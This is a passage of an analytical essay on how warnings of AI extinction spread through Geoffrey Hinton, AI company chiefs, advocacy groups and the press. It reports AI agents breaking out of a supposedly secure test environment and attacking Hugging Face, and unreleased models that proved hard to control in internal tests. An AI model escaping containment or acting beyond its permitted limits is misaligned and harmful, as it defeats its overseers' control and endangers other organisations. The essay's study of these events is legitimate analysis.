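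Judging by its own words, CAIS passes all three tests for an availability entrepreneur. It wanted to focus public attention on the risk of extinction, cut the text so as not to dilute the message, and wanted governments to treat the danger as a priority. FLI also passes them, but for the danger of advanced AI in general. It prepared the letter under embargo, chose phrases that were easy to repeat, and asked companies and governments to act. It is less clear whether FLI was also spreading the extinction claim in particular. The letter hints at extinction without using the word, and by 2026 FLI was building a coalition around a declaration that it could sum up without mentioning extinction.

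Most of the signatories do not count as having planned to spread the belief, because they signed a text that somebody else had written, and a signature alone is weak evidence of such a plan. Some did more than sign. One signatory of the CAIS sentence wrote in a comment on the forum post about giving talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. Nearly all of those talks include a slide with the full sentence and a selection of the names.

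## What did Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google add?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, a month before the Center for AI Safety put him at the top of its list of signatories. He was 75 and had worked at Google half time for ten years. The *New York Times* published the news of his departure on 1 May. Within days he had repeated his warning to the BBC, *MIT Technology Review*, the *Guardian* and the *Spectator*, and at a technology conference.

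Hinton had already talked about extinction in March, while he still worked at Google. When a CBS interviewer asked him what the chances were of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, put them somewhere between zero and 100 per cent, and said it was "not inconceivable". So his departure mostly added a story about the man giving the warning, and reporters simplified parts of that story within the week.

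### Why he left

Hinton thought the *Times* reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left to criticise Google, and he objected on Twitter the same day. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post, in which he says that he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. TechPowerUp reported that he also told the BBC his praise for the company would be more credible if he did not work there.

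Hinton's correction mattered because a resignation "in conscience" can make people suspect that managers are hiding risks, as Kasperson and colleagues had noted. He was telling people not to draw that conclusion about Google.

But the wish to speak freely was only part of Hinton's explanation. The Associated Press reported, in a story Fortune (2023) carried on 4 May, that he had resigned "specifically" to share his concerns. At the conference that week, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gave his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence as his reasons. In June 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh, in an oral history interview, that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. A year later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed by The Singju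 Post), he said he had wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. The wish to speak freely affected only the exact date, he said, because he wanted to leave Google before the 2023 conference.

These accounts are compatible if Hinton left because of his age but chose when to leave because of the warning. But the two accounts that give age the most weight are also the latest, and the earliest, the tweet, does not mention it.

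### Why people listened

Hinton had helped to invent the technology he was now worried about. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* lists his main achievements. In the 1980s he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. He shared the Turing Award for 2018 with two other researchers. Many reports of his departure summed up this record by calling him the "godfather of AI".

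Hinton had also been right before when most of his field was wrong. In WNYC Studios' podcast *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman, an editor at the *New Yorker*, gave this as the reason for Hinton's importance. Hinton's memories of Edinburgh in the 1970s support this. Nearly everyone there told him that neural networks were a waste of time. He kept promising his supervisor that he would give them up if he could not make them work in six months, and then asking for another six. People could reasonably conclude that he deserves a hearing when he disagrees with the majority. Still, it was one success, and knowing how to train a network is not enough to predict what a machine cleverer than people would do. Hinton agrees with the last point, and said on the podcast that anyone who claims to know exactly what will happen is "talking nonsense".

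His change of mind probably helped the warning as much as his prizes did. Hinton had until recently thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, so he was harder to ignore than a lifelong opponent of AI would have been. He gave two reasons for the change. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had always regarded as a landmark. The other was that identical copies of a digital model can share whatever any of them learns. Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it. He said on the podcast that other people had recognised the danger 20 years earlier.

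As the media retold Hinton's change of mind, his partial regret became a complete one, and its reported cause grew from misuse of AI to a threat to humanity. TechPowerUp, summarising the *Times* interview, wrote that "a part of him" regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the interview that he regretted the work because people could misuse AI, without the qualification. Three days later, Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, wrote that he regretted it "because of the threat it poses to humanity". In October, Hinton told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

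### How much the departure cost him

Giving up a job can be a costly signal, a sacrifice that makes a claim more credible. It works only if someone who did not believe the claim would have been unwilling to make it. Hinton's departure looked like a strong signal because he was a vice president at one of the world's richest companies and left to warn people about its main line of research.

Hinton gave up little by leaving Google. The job was half time, and he was 75 and wanted to retire. He had joined at 65 because he needed several million dollars to make sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would always be provided for. Google paid $44 million for the small company he had founded with two students, so by 2023 he had presumably reached that goal. By his account, Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and he could have spoken about the subject there, but he would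 have censored himself because it felt wrong to damage his employer. He might well have retired that spring even if he had not feared AI.

The harm to Hinton's reputation is harder to judge. He was warning that his life's work might end in catastrophe at a time when, as he recalled in the Edinburgh interview, many people were calling that idea science fiction. Yann LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, still believed that people would stay in control of the machines they built. A younger scientist might have lost grants or collaborators by saying what Hinton said, but Hinton no longer needed either.

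Hinton's resignation is weak evidence of how strongly he believed the warning, but it did make him more independent. Critics of the pause letter had suspected that it was a way to advertise AI companies' products, and it was hard to accuse a retired professor of that.

### From "not inconceivable" to "10 to 20 per cent"

Hinton declined to give CBS a usable number in March 2023. He later gave percentages, but not always for the same period.

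| Date | Where he said it | Chance that AI wipes out humanity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | Between 0 and 100%; "not inconceivable" |
| June 2024 | Question session with METR, which tests AI models | More than 50% on his own reading; 10 to 20% all things considered |
| 2024 | BBC *Today* | 10 to 20% |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | 10 to 20%, "just gut" |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | More than 10% within ten years |
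| October 2026 | *The Guardian* | 10 to 20% in the coming decades |

The two BBC figures come from *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. It dates a figure of about 10 per cent to 2023 but names no interview in which Hinton gave it. The *Today* presenter asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance, so some such number was already in circulation. Hinton replied that he had not really changed it, then gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent. Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister also in the studio, remarked that the number was going up. Hinton answered that if it had moved at all, it had moved up, but 字母榜 reports only that he raised it.

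The entries in this table are not comparable enough to show a trend. In March 2023 Hinton declined to estimate the chance, while his later range allows for people's ability to find a solution. The time limits also differ. A chance of more than 10 per cent in the next ten years would account for at least half of a 20 per cent chance spread over several decades, but there is no sign that Hinton meant the figures to be compared this way.

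The most revealing entry is the METR session, where Hinton put the danger above 50 per cent on his own reading of the evidence, but at 10 to 20 per cent once he took account of what other people thought. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but it means the famous figure already includes his colleagues' views. If somebody hears similar figures from those colleagues and concludes that several experts reached the same answer independently, they are counting some of the same opinions twice. People made the same error in Kuran and Sunstein's waste-dump story, but in Hinton's case listening to others made the message less alarming.

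### Jensen Huang's objection

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. He said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that this one was "not grounded on science". 澎湃新闻's *我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026) summarised his further complaint that the figure was a famous scientist's personal intuition and that, once it carried authority, it badly distorted the public's understanding.

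In a *Guardian* interview of 13 October, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk (Constantin 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He said that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Huang is right that no research produced the number, and Hinton had himself called it "just gut". Huang also has a point about authority, because someone who hears "10 to 20 per cent" from an eminent scientist may well take it for the result of a calculation. But Huang puts the chance at zero, according to 字母榜, and no research supports that either. Hinton said on *Newsnight* that nobody can assess the risk scientifically because nothing like it has happened before, so everyone relies on intuition, and people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use,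 so the remark was plainly meant for Huang. It is a reason to be wary of his judgement, but it does not show that he is mistaken.

Hinton's bus comparison is weaker than it sounds. People would refuse to board at a 10 per cent risk but not at one in ten million, so the comparison depends on a number that Hinton had just declined to defend as a prediction. He could make the more modest claim that the chance is too large to ignore, but he would then have to argue for it without the percentage. A passenger can also easily wait for the next bus, whereas Hinton expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and education and does not think anyone will stop its development.

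### The Nobel Prize and the warnings of 2026

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for his work on neural networks. Two days after the announcement, Confino (2024) presented both sides of his reputation in the headline of *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, which ends with the words "of alarm". The Nobel committee awarded the prize for research he had done decades earlier and was not endorsing his opinion about extinction. But the prize gave reporters a credential that readers recognise more readily than the Turing Award, and they were still using it to introduce his warnings in the autumn of 2026.

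Hinton gave many warnings that autumn. After speaking at a Senate briefing in September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview with the *Atlantic* a week later, in which he explained how a harmless instruction could turn out badly. An AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. He added that a very clever one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. He worried that present systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing.

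By then Hinton could also cite an incident involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told the *Guardian* that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The hack was very far from human extinction, but it gave his audience a real example to remember.

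On the day of the *Guardian* interview, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported Hinton's warning in early November that it might take a serious incident before governments regulated AI properly, and that humanity might have been better off never developing it. On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton had warned Channel 4 News that AI would have its own equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

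### Expert witness or campaigner?

The case for calling Hinton an expert witness rests mostly on the first weeks after he announced his departure. Reporters and politicians came to him, and he had little advice to give them, whereas an activist with an agenda would normally have brought a demand. He told the *Guardian* in May 2023 that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since the announcement, and Elon Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House all wanted his advice. "I'm not a policy guy," he said, and he wished he had a simple solution, as there was for climate change, where people could stop burning carbon.

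The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) states that after leaving Google, Hinton "began a campaign" to persuade governments, companies and citizens. That is a podcast page's summary, and his own statements are better evidence. He timed his exit so that he could speak freely at a conference, and in June 2025 he called warning people his "main mission". He is also good at finding images that make an unfamiliar danger easy to picture. In The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he compared AI to aliens who had landed unnoticed because they spoke such good English, and he was still talking about "alien beings" in October 2026. In other interviews he compared people to frogs, or to three-year-olds among adults.

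Hinton meets the first of the three tests because he set out to make the danger more salient. The second test concerns the choice of material, and in the Edinburgh interview he came close to admitting that he met it too. He said he had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as fiction. His reason was fair, but his choice meant that audiences heard most about the risk he considered longest-term.

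Hinton changed on the third test, which is whether he wants others to repeat the claim or act on it. In 2023 he asked only that people get together and think hard about the problem. By June 2025 he wanted the public to press governments to make companies work on safety, and in 2026 he was calling for independent evaluators to test AI models. He is therefore now an availability entrepreneur, while still being an expert whom reporters call. If he remembers his motives correctly, he was close to being an availability entrepreneur from the week he left Google.

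Hinton usually tells interviewers that the chance of AI causing human extinction is 10 to 20 per cent, although he has also told them that his own reading of the evidence put it above 50. His use of the lower figure suggests that he is not trying to frighten people as much as possible.

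## Why did heads of AI companies warn about their own products?

Hinton was hard to accuse of advertising because he had left the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have all warned about AI while running companies that build it. There are four common explanations: they believe what they say, they are advertising how powerful their products are, they want regulation that would hinder rivals, or they want protection from blame if something goes wrong. More than one can be true of the same person, but each gives us different expectations about when these men spoke, what they asked for and what they lost by speaking.

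### Before they had anything to sell

Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He had already discussed the danger with Hassabis. According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, Musk told Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis, amused, replied that the AI would follow them there.

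Altman was more explicit. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. In the second part, he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, ideally in a way that slowed bad developers and sped up good ones. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and had no commercial product until 2020.

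Altman also made the argument in private. In May 2015 he wrote in an email to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to develop it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. A private email is better evidence of belief than a blog post, but it isn't perfect evidence, because Altman was looking for support for a new laboratory and Musk was rich and known to fear AI.

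Amodei dates his concern about AI to 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he pointed to research on AI's risks that he had joined "long before Anthropic was founded". That research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions didn't mention the vase. The paper set aside extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, on the grounds that they led to speculation. It supports Amodei's claim that he worried about AI early, but it doesn't show that he was warning of extinction at the time.

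Hassabis is harder to categorize, because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has been building AI for as long as he has been talking about its dangers. When Google bought the company in 2014, he and his co-founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

### What they said once they had products

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, an industry critic testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was causing "significant harm to the world". He also proposed a new agency to license the most capable models.

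In the terms of the 1988 framework, Blumenthal was an amplification station that weakened the message. Altman, who had written it, did not object, but two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. That October, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Hassabis has avoided giving a number, but in July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

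In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI. Quartz listed its main subjects as bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval at work and the concentration of wealth. Amodei (2026) also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

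The tone changed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

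#### The July letter

A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models. By the next day there were more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

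The signatories worried that AI systems could do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the result. They wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing progress across the industry.

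That request is modest, since it commits no company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the option of one. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

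#### The calls to slow down

By September two of the most prominent signatories were asking for more than an option. On September 6 Pachocki wrote in an essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

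Amodei followed on 12 September, a few days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. He cited the start of recursive self-improvement that summer and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

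Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman agreed with the call the same day. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that he wrote on X that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk supported the call too, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that three chief executives wanted a global slowdown. According to a headline in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

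In his November essay, Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He asked instead for laws requiring audits, risk assessments and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Why reporters listen

When heads of AI companies warn about AI, one advantage they have over activists is that only people inside the companies have worked with the unreleased models. Reporters therefore reasonably assume that company heads know something outsiders don't.

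The speaker also seems to be arguing against his own interest. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams demonstrated in 1966 that this makes a speaker more persuasive, using statements attributed to a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Listeners took the second opinion seriously because they could not attribute it to self-interest.

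Journalists covering AI often make the speaker's position part of the story. Constantin (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki's conclusion "reads oddly" from someone in his job. Axios reported that the July breach had rattled "even Altman". Huamani (2026) focused on the company's contradictions in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

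Both advantages are weaker than they look. An executive with access to a model can learn how it behaved in recent tests, but that is far from knowing whether later models will kill everyone, and outsiders can't check even the tests without access of their own. A warning goes against the speaker's interest only if it harms him. A car maker who says his brakes might fail will sell fewer cars, but it is much less obvious what happens to an AI executive who says his product might become too clever for anyone to control.

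### Do they believe it?

Sincere leaders would have said similar things in private and before they could profit from doing so, and they would sometimes accept a loss for their beliefs. Musk and Altman were already giving such warnings in 2014 and early 2015, when neither was selling an AI model, no journalist was pressing them for a view on extinction, and most people found the idea eccentric. Those statements are hard to explain unless the two men meant them.

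The obvious objection is that people who think a technology might kill everyone should not build it. This objection applies most strongly to Musk, who incorporated his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 9 March 2023 and within three weeks signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking AI laboratories to pause. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before Pachocki's essay. On the day of the essay, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

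The leaders usually answer, as Altman did in his email, that somebody will build AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Amodei extends this argument with what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly can attract the best staff, and that its rivals then copy its safety practices to compete for them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

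This answer is consistent, but it means that building AI tells us nothing about a person's sincerity, since both sincere and insincere people would do it. We have to look at smaller decisions. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, but that it gives priority to recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised his candour but noted that OpenAI was hardly trying to steer away from recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz would have preferred it to be worse at that and better at mathematics or medical research.

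#### What the warnings cost

The companies have made some visible sacrifices. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access before any law required it to. A spokesperson said the company had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could improve security. Amodei says Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. OpenAI adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

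On 12 September, the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported his remark that an offering would come at an "ill-advised moment", partly because of the work needed on safety. If Altman was postponing a valuable sale because of safety, that is a costly signal. But a company can have several reasons to delay an offering, and one that can still raise money privately may not lose much by waiting.

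Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Because companies would lose little by joining, the slowdown is more likely to happen, but his support for it is also weaker evidence that he believes the warning. A decision by Anthropic to slow down alone, at a real loss, while its rivals carried on would be stronger evidence.

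Amodei was also late to support a pause. He thinks one "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The argument is reasonable, and someone who sincerely believed it would have changed his mind at about the time Amodei did. But by September 2026 Anthropic was also in the lead.

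### Does doom sell?

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (October 2026) that warnings of extinction help AI companies sell their technology. He reasoned that an AI company's value depends on what people expect its technology to do later, so it must sell the most powerful technology in history to justify the investment, and nothing seems more powerful than something that might wipe out civilisation. He joked that an AI able to do that could surely handle your work emails. He also pointed out that leading researchers and executives had demanded a moratorium in very similar language in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars had been invested since then.

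Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing in his resignation post. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Several of his former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

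Stronger support came on 24 November, when Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

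By Mills's account, people at AI companies voiced their fear even when no customer was in the room, telling colleagues that a product should never go on sale. This suggests that the fear was not only a pitch to customers and investors. The evidence is limited because her sources were anonymous, frightened people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and many of her sources were worried about control and safe release, which is not the same as expecting extinction.

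The report is also weaker evidence that the executives were sincere than that their staff were, since a chief executive may have other reasons for repeating an engineer's sincere warning. Employees told Mills that they feared their bosses would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Serazio had already allowed that the warnings might be sincere. He wrote that they were part of the sale, "intentional or not", and that they could be "both alarmist and advertising". Coxon was answering a claim about motive, but Serazio's claim is about the warnings' effect, so it would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were truly worried.

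There is little evidence that warnings of doom help companies to sell. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they still bought $81.3 billion of its shares on 19 November. The price closed 17 per cent above the offer on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning did not drive investors away, but it may not have attracted them either, since Anthropic was also growing very fast and had just reported two profitable quarters.

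Serazio's own research suggests the opposite. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and describes some in which people use it to organise a book club or write a eulogy. The companies evidently prefer to advertise AI as something familiar and everyday. Commercials are aimed at consumers, so they don't show whether warnings of extinction appeal to investors. But Altman cited safety as a reason not to sell shares that year, which would be odd if talk of danger raised their price.

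Looking dangerous can also stop a company's sales. In the two months before the July letter, the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of what officials thought the model could do.

Another kind of advertising fits the evidence better. A reputation for taking danger seriously is commercially useful, even if the danger itself puts people off. Amodei says so openly, and he regards this advantage as the way to make rivals behave better. In his November essay, he described asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He added that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way.

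### Rules that hinder rivals

The suspicion that AI leaders wanted regulation to keep out competitors goes back to Altman's testimony in 2023. A licence costs a large company relatively little but may keep a small one out of the market, which critics call regulatory capture. If that was the aim, the leaders would be expected to have favoured laws that burden newcomers most.

The heads of AI companies mostly didn't seek rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Altman told senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. The following year, California considered SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies and spared most of their smaller competitors. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic criticised the first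 version, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

OpenAI supported regulation in general but resisted particular rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high risk" category of the AI Act, while Altman was travelling the world asking for oversight. In May 2025 he told the Senate that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous", according to the *Washington Post*, although he had proposed a licence two years earlier. Politics in Washington and competition from China had changed in between, but if he sincerely thought his product might end the world, he would have needed a good reason to drop the idea.

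Regulatory capture is a more serious worry for the proposals of 2026. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He concluded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the industry should not police itself and that Amodei in particular should have less power.

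Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic depends on how it is designed. If the law limits how fast every company may improve its models, the leader stays ahead. A ceiling that only the strongest models have reached would instead make the leader wait while the others catch up. Altman and Musk could each mean something different by "pacing", and their agreement on the platform X committed neither to anything. Amodei openly wants to hinder Chinese rivals by having the United States keep its controls on exports to China while it negotiates on safety.

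Amodei has also asked governments to require other companies to accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done voluntarily. A cynic would say he wants competitors to bear the same costs as Anthropic, but he would also want this law if he believed his own warning, because evaluators at one company cannot prevent an accident at another.

### Protection against blame

The fourth explanation fits Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, extremely well. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranked the list of dangers Anthropic gave investors among the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, found that the list also included Amodei's reputation.

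Securities law requires a company to tell people buying its shares what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic's leaders had been discussing catastrophic risk in public for years, so its prospectus could hardly omit it. The prospectus is therefore poor evidence of their motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both have had to include a similar warning. As Direct Message News observed, the law also protects only the people buying the shares, although the risk of extinction extends to everyone.

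Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for the warnings outside the prospectus. In 2015 Altman had no AI company that anyone could blame. Since then the warnings have probably increased the leaders' legal exposure, because someone who says his product could be catastrophic and then sells it can't later plead ignorance. If OpenAI's models caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would surely quote Pachocki's statement that no lab has solved alignment. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have asked him not to publish it, but Altman reposted it and called it important.

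A milder version of this explanation is more plausible. OpenAI needed to look responsible after the Hugging Face attack, and talking about a slower pace was one way to do it. But Altman would also have talked that way if the attack had simply frightened him, so his remarks that summer are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Which of them are availability entrepreneurs?

The three tests are easier to apply than the four explanations because they don't depend on a person's motive. Musk passes all three. He chose the image of a demon, repeated the warning for years, and in 2017 told American state governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk" and that they should regulate it before it did harm. He also funded the Future of Life Institute's first research grants.

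Amodei is an availability entrepreneur for the dangers of AI. He plans his publicity carefully, and he wants laws and has drafted principles for them. He gave his January essay to reporters before publication, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), and opened it with a scene from the film *Contact*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen 90.

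He is less clearly one for the extinction claim. The disaster he described in most detail in September was a hijacked internet, and in January he had criticised people who talk about doom in religious terms. Like the Future of Life Institute, he seems to have found that other dangers are more persuasive to the public.

Altman met the tests in 2015, when he published an unsolicited essay on the end of humanity with a list of things for governments to do. Since then he has more often relayed other people's warnings. At the Senate hearing he let a weaker version of his own claim stand, and in September 2026 he passed on Pachocki's warning and then Amodei's to a large audience, with his approval. Pachocki fits the description better. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalled a night in 2023 when he and a colleague sat in the office after a breakthrough, "wondering how to alert people to the significance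 of this".

The evidence is too weak to tell why Hassabis warned about AI. He signed the sentence about extinction and has called for international oversight, so he wants people to act. But he has mostly discussed the danger when interviewers raised it, and he declines to estimate its probability. The closest he has come to a memorable image of it is an AI that follows people to Mars.

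## How did news organisations change the message?

Executives and scientists could publish warnings themselves, but most of the public heard the warnings through news organisations. A newsroom does what the lone reporter did in Kasperson and colleagues' food additive example, but with several people handling the message in turn. An editor picks the story, a reporter decides whom to call, and someone else may write the headline or find the picture. Other outlets then copy the result.

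### Which warnings get into the news

Frightening stories about AI attract readers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who is writing a book critical of AI doom, gathered examples for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* wrote in a since-deleted tweet that an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. An essay by the investor Ian Hogarth about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt chose these examples to make a point, but Rose's does compare two articles on the same subject in the same newspaper.

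The journalists she interviewed also had reasons unrelated to clicks. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company", and that holding people to account is a large part of what news is for. Timothy B. Lee blamed money, writing that shallow or sensational stories about technology cost less to produce than careful ones and often attract more attention.

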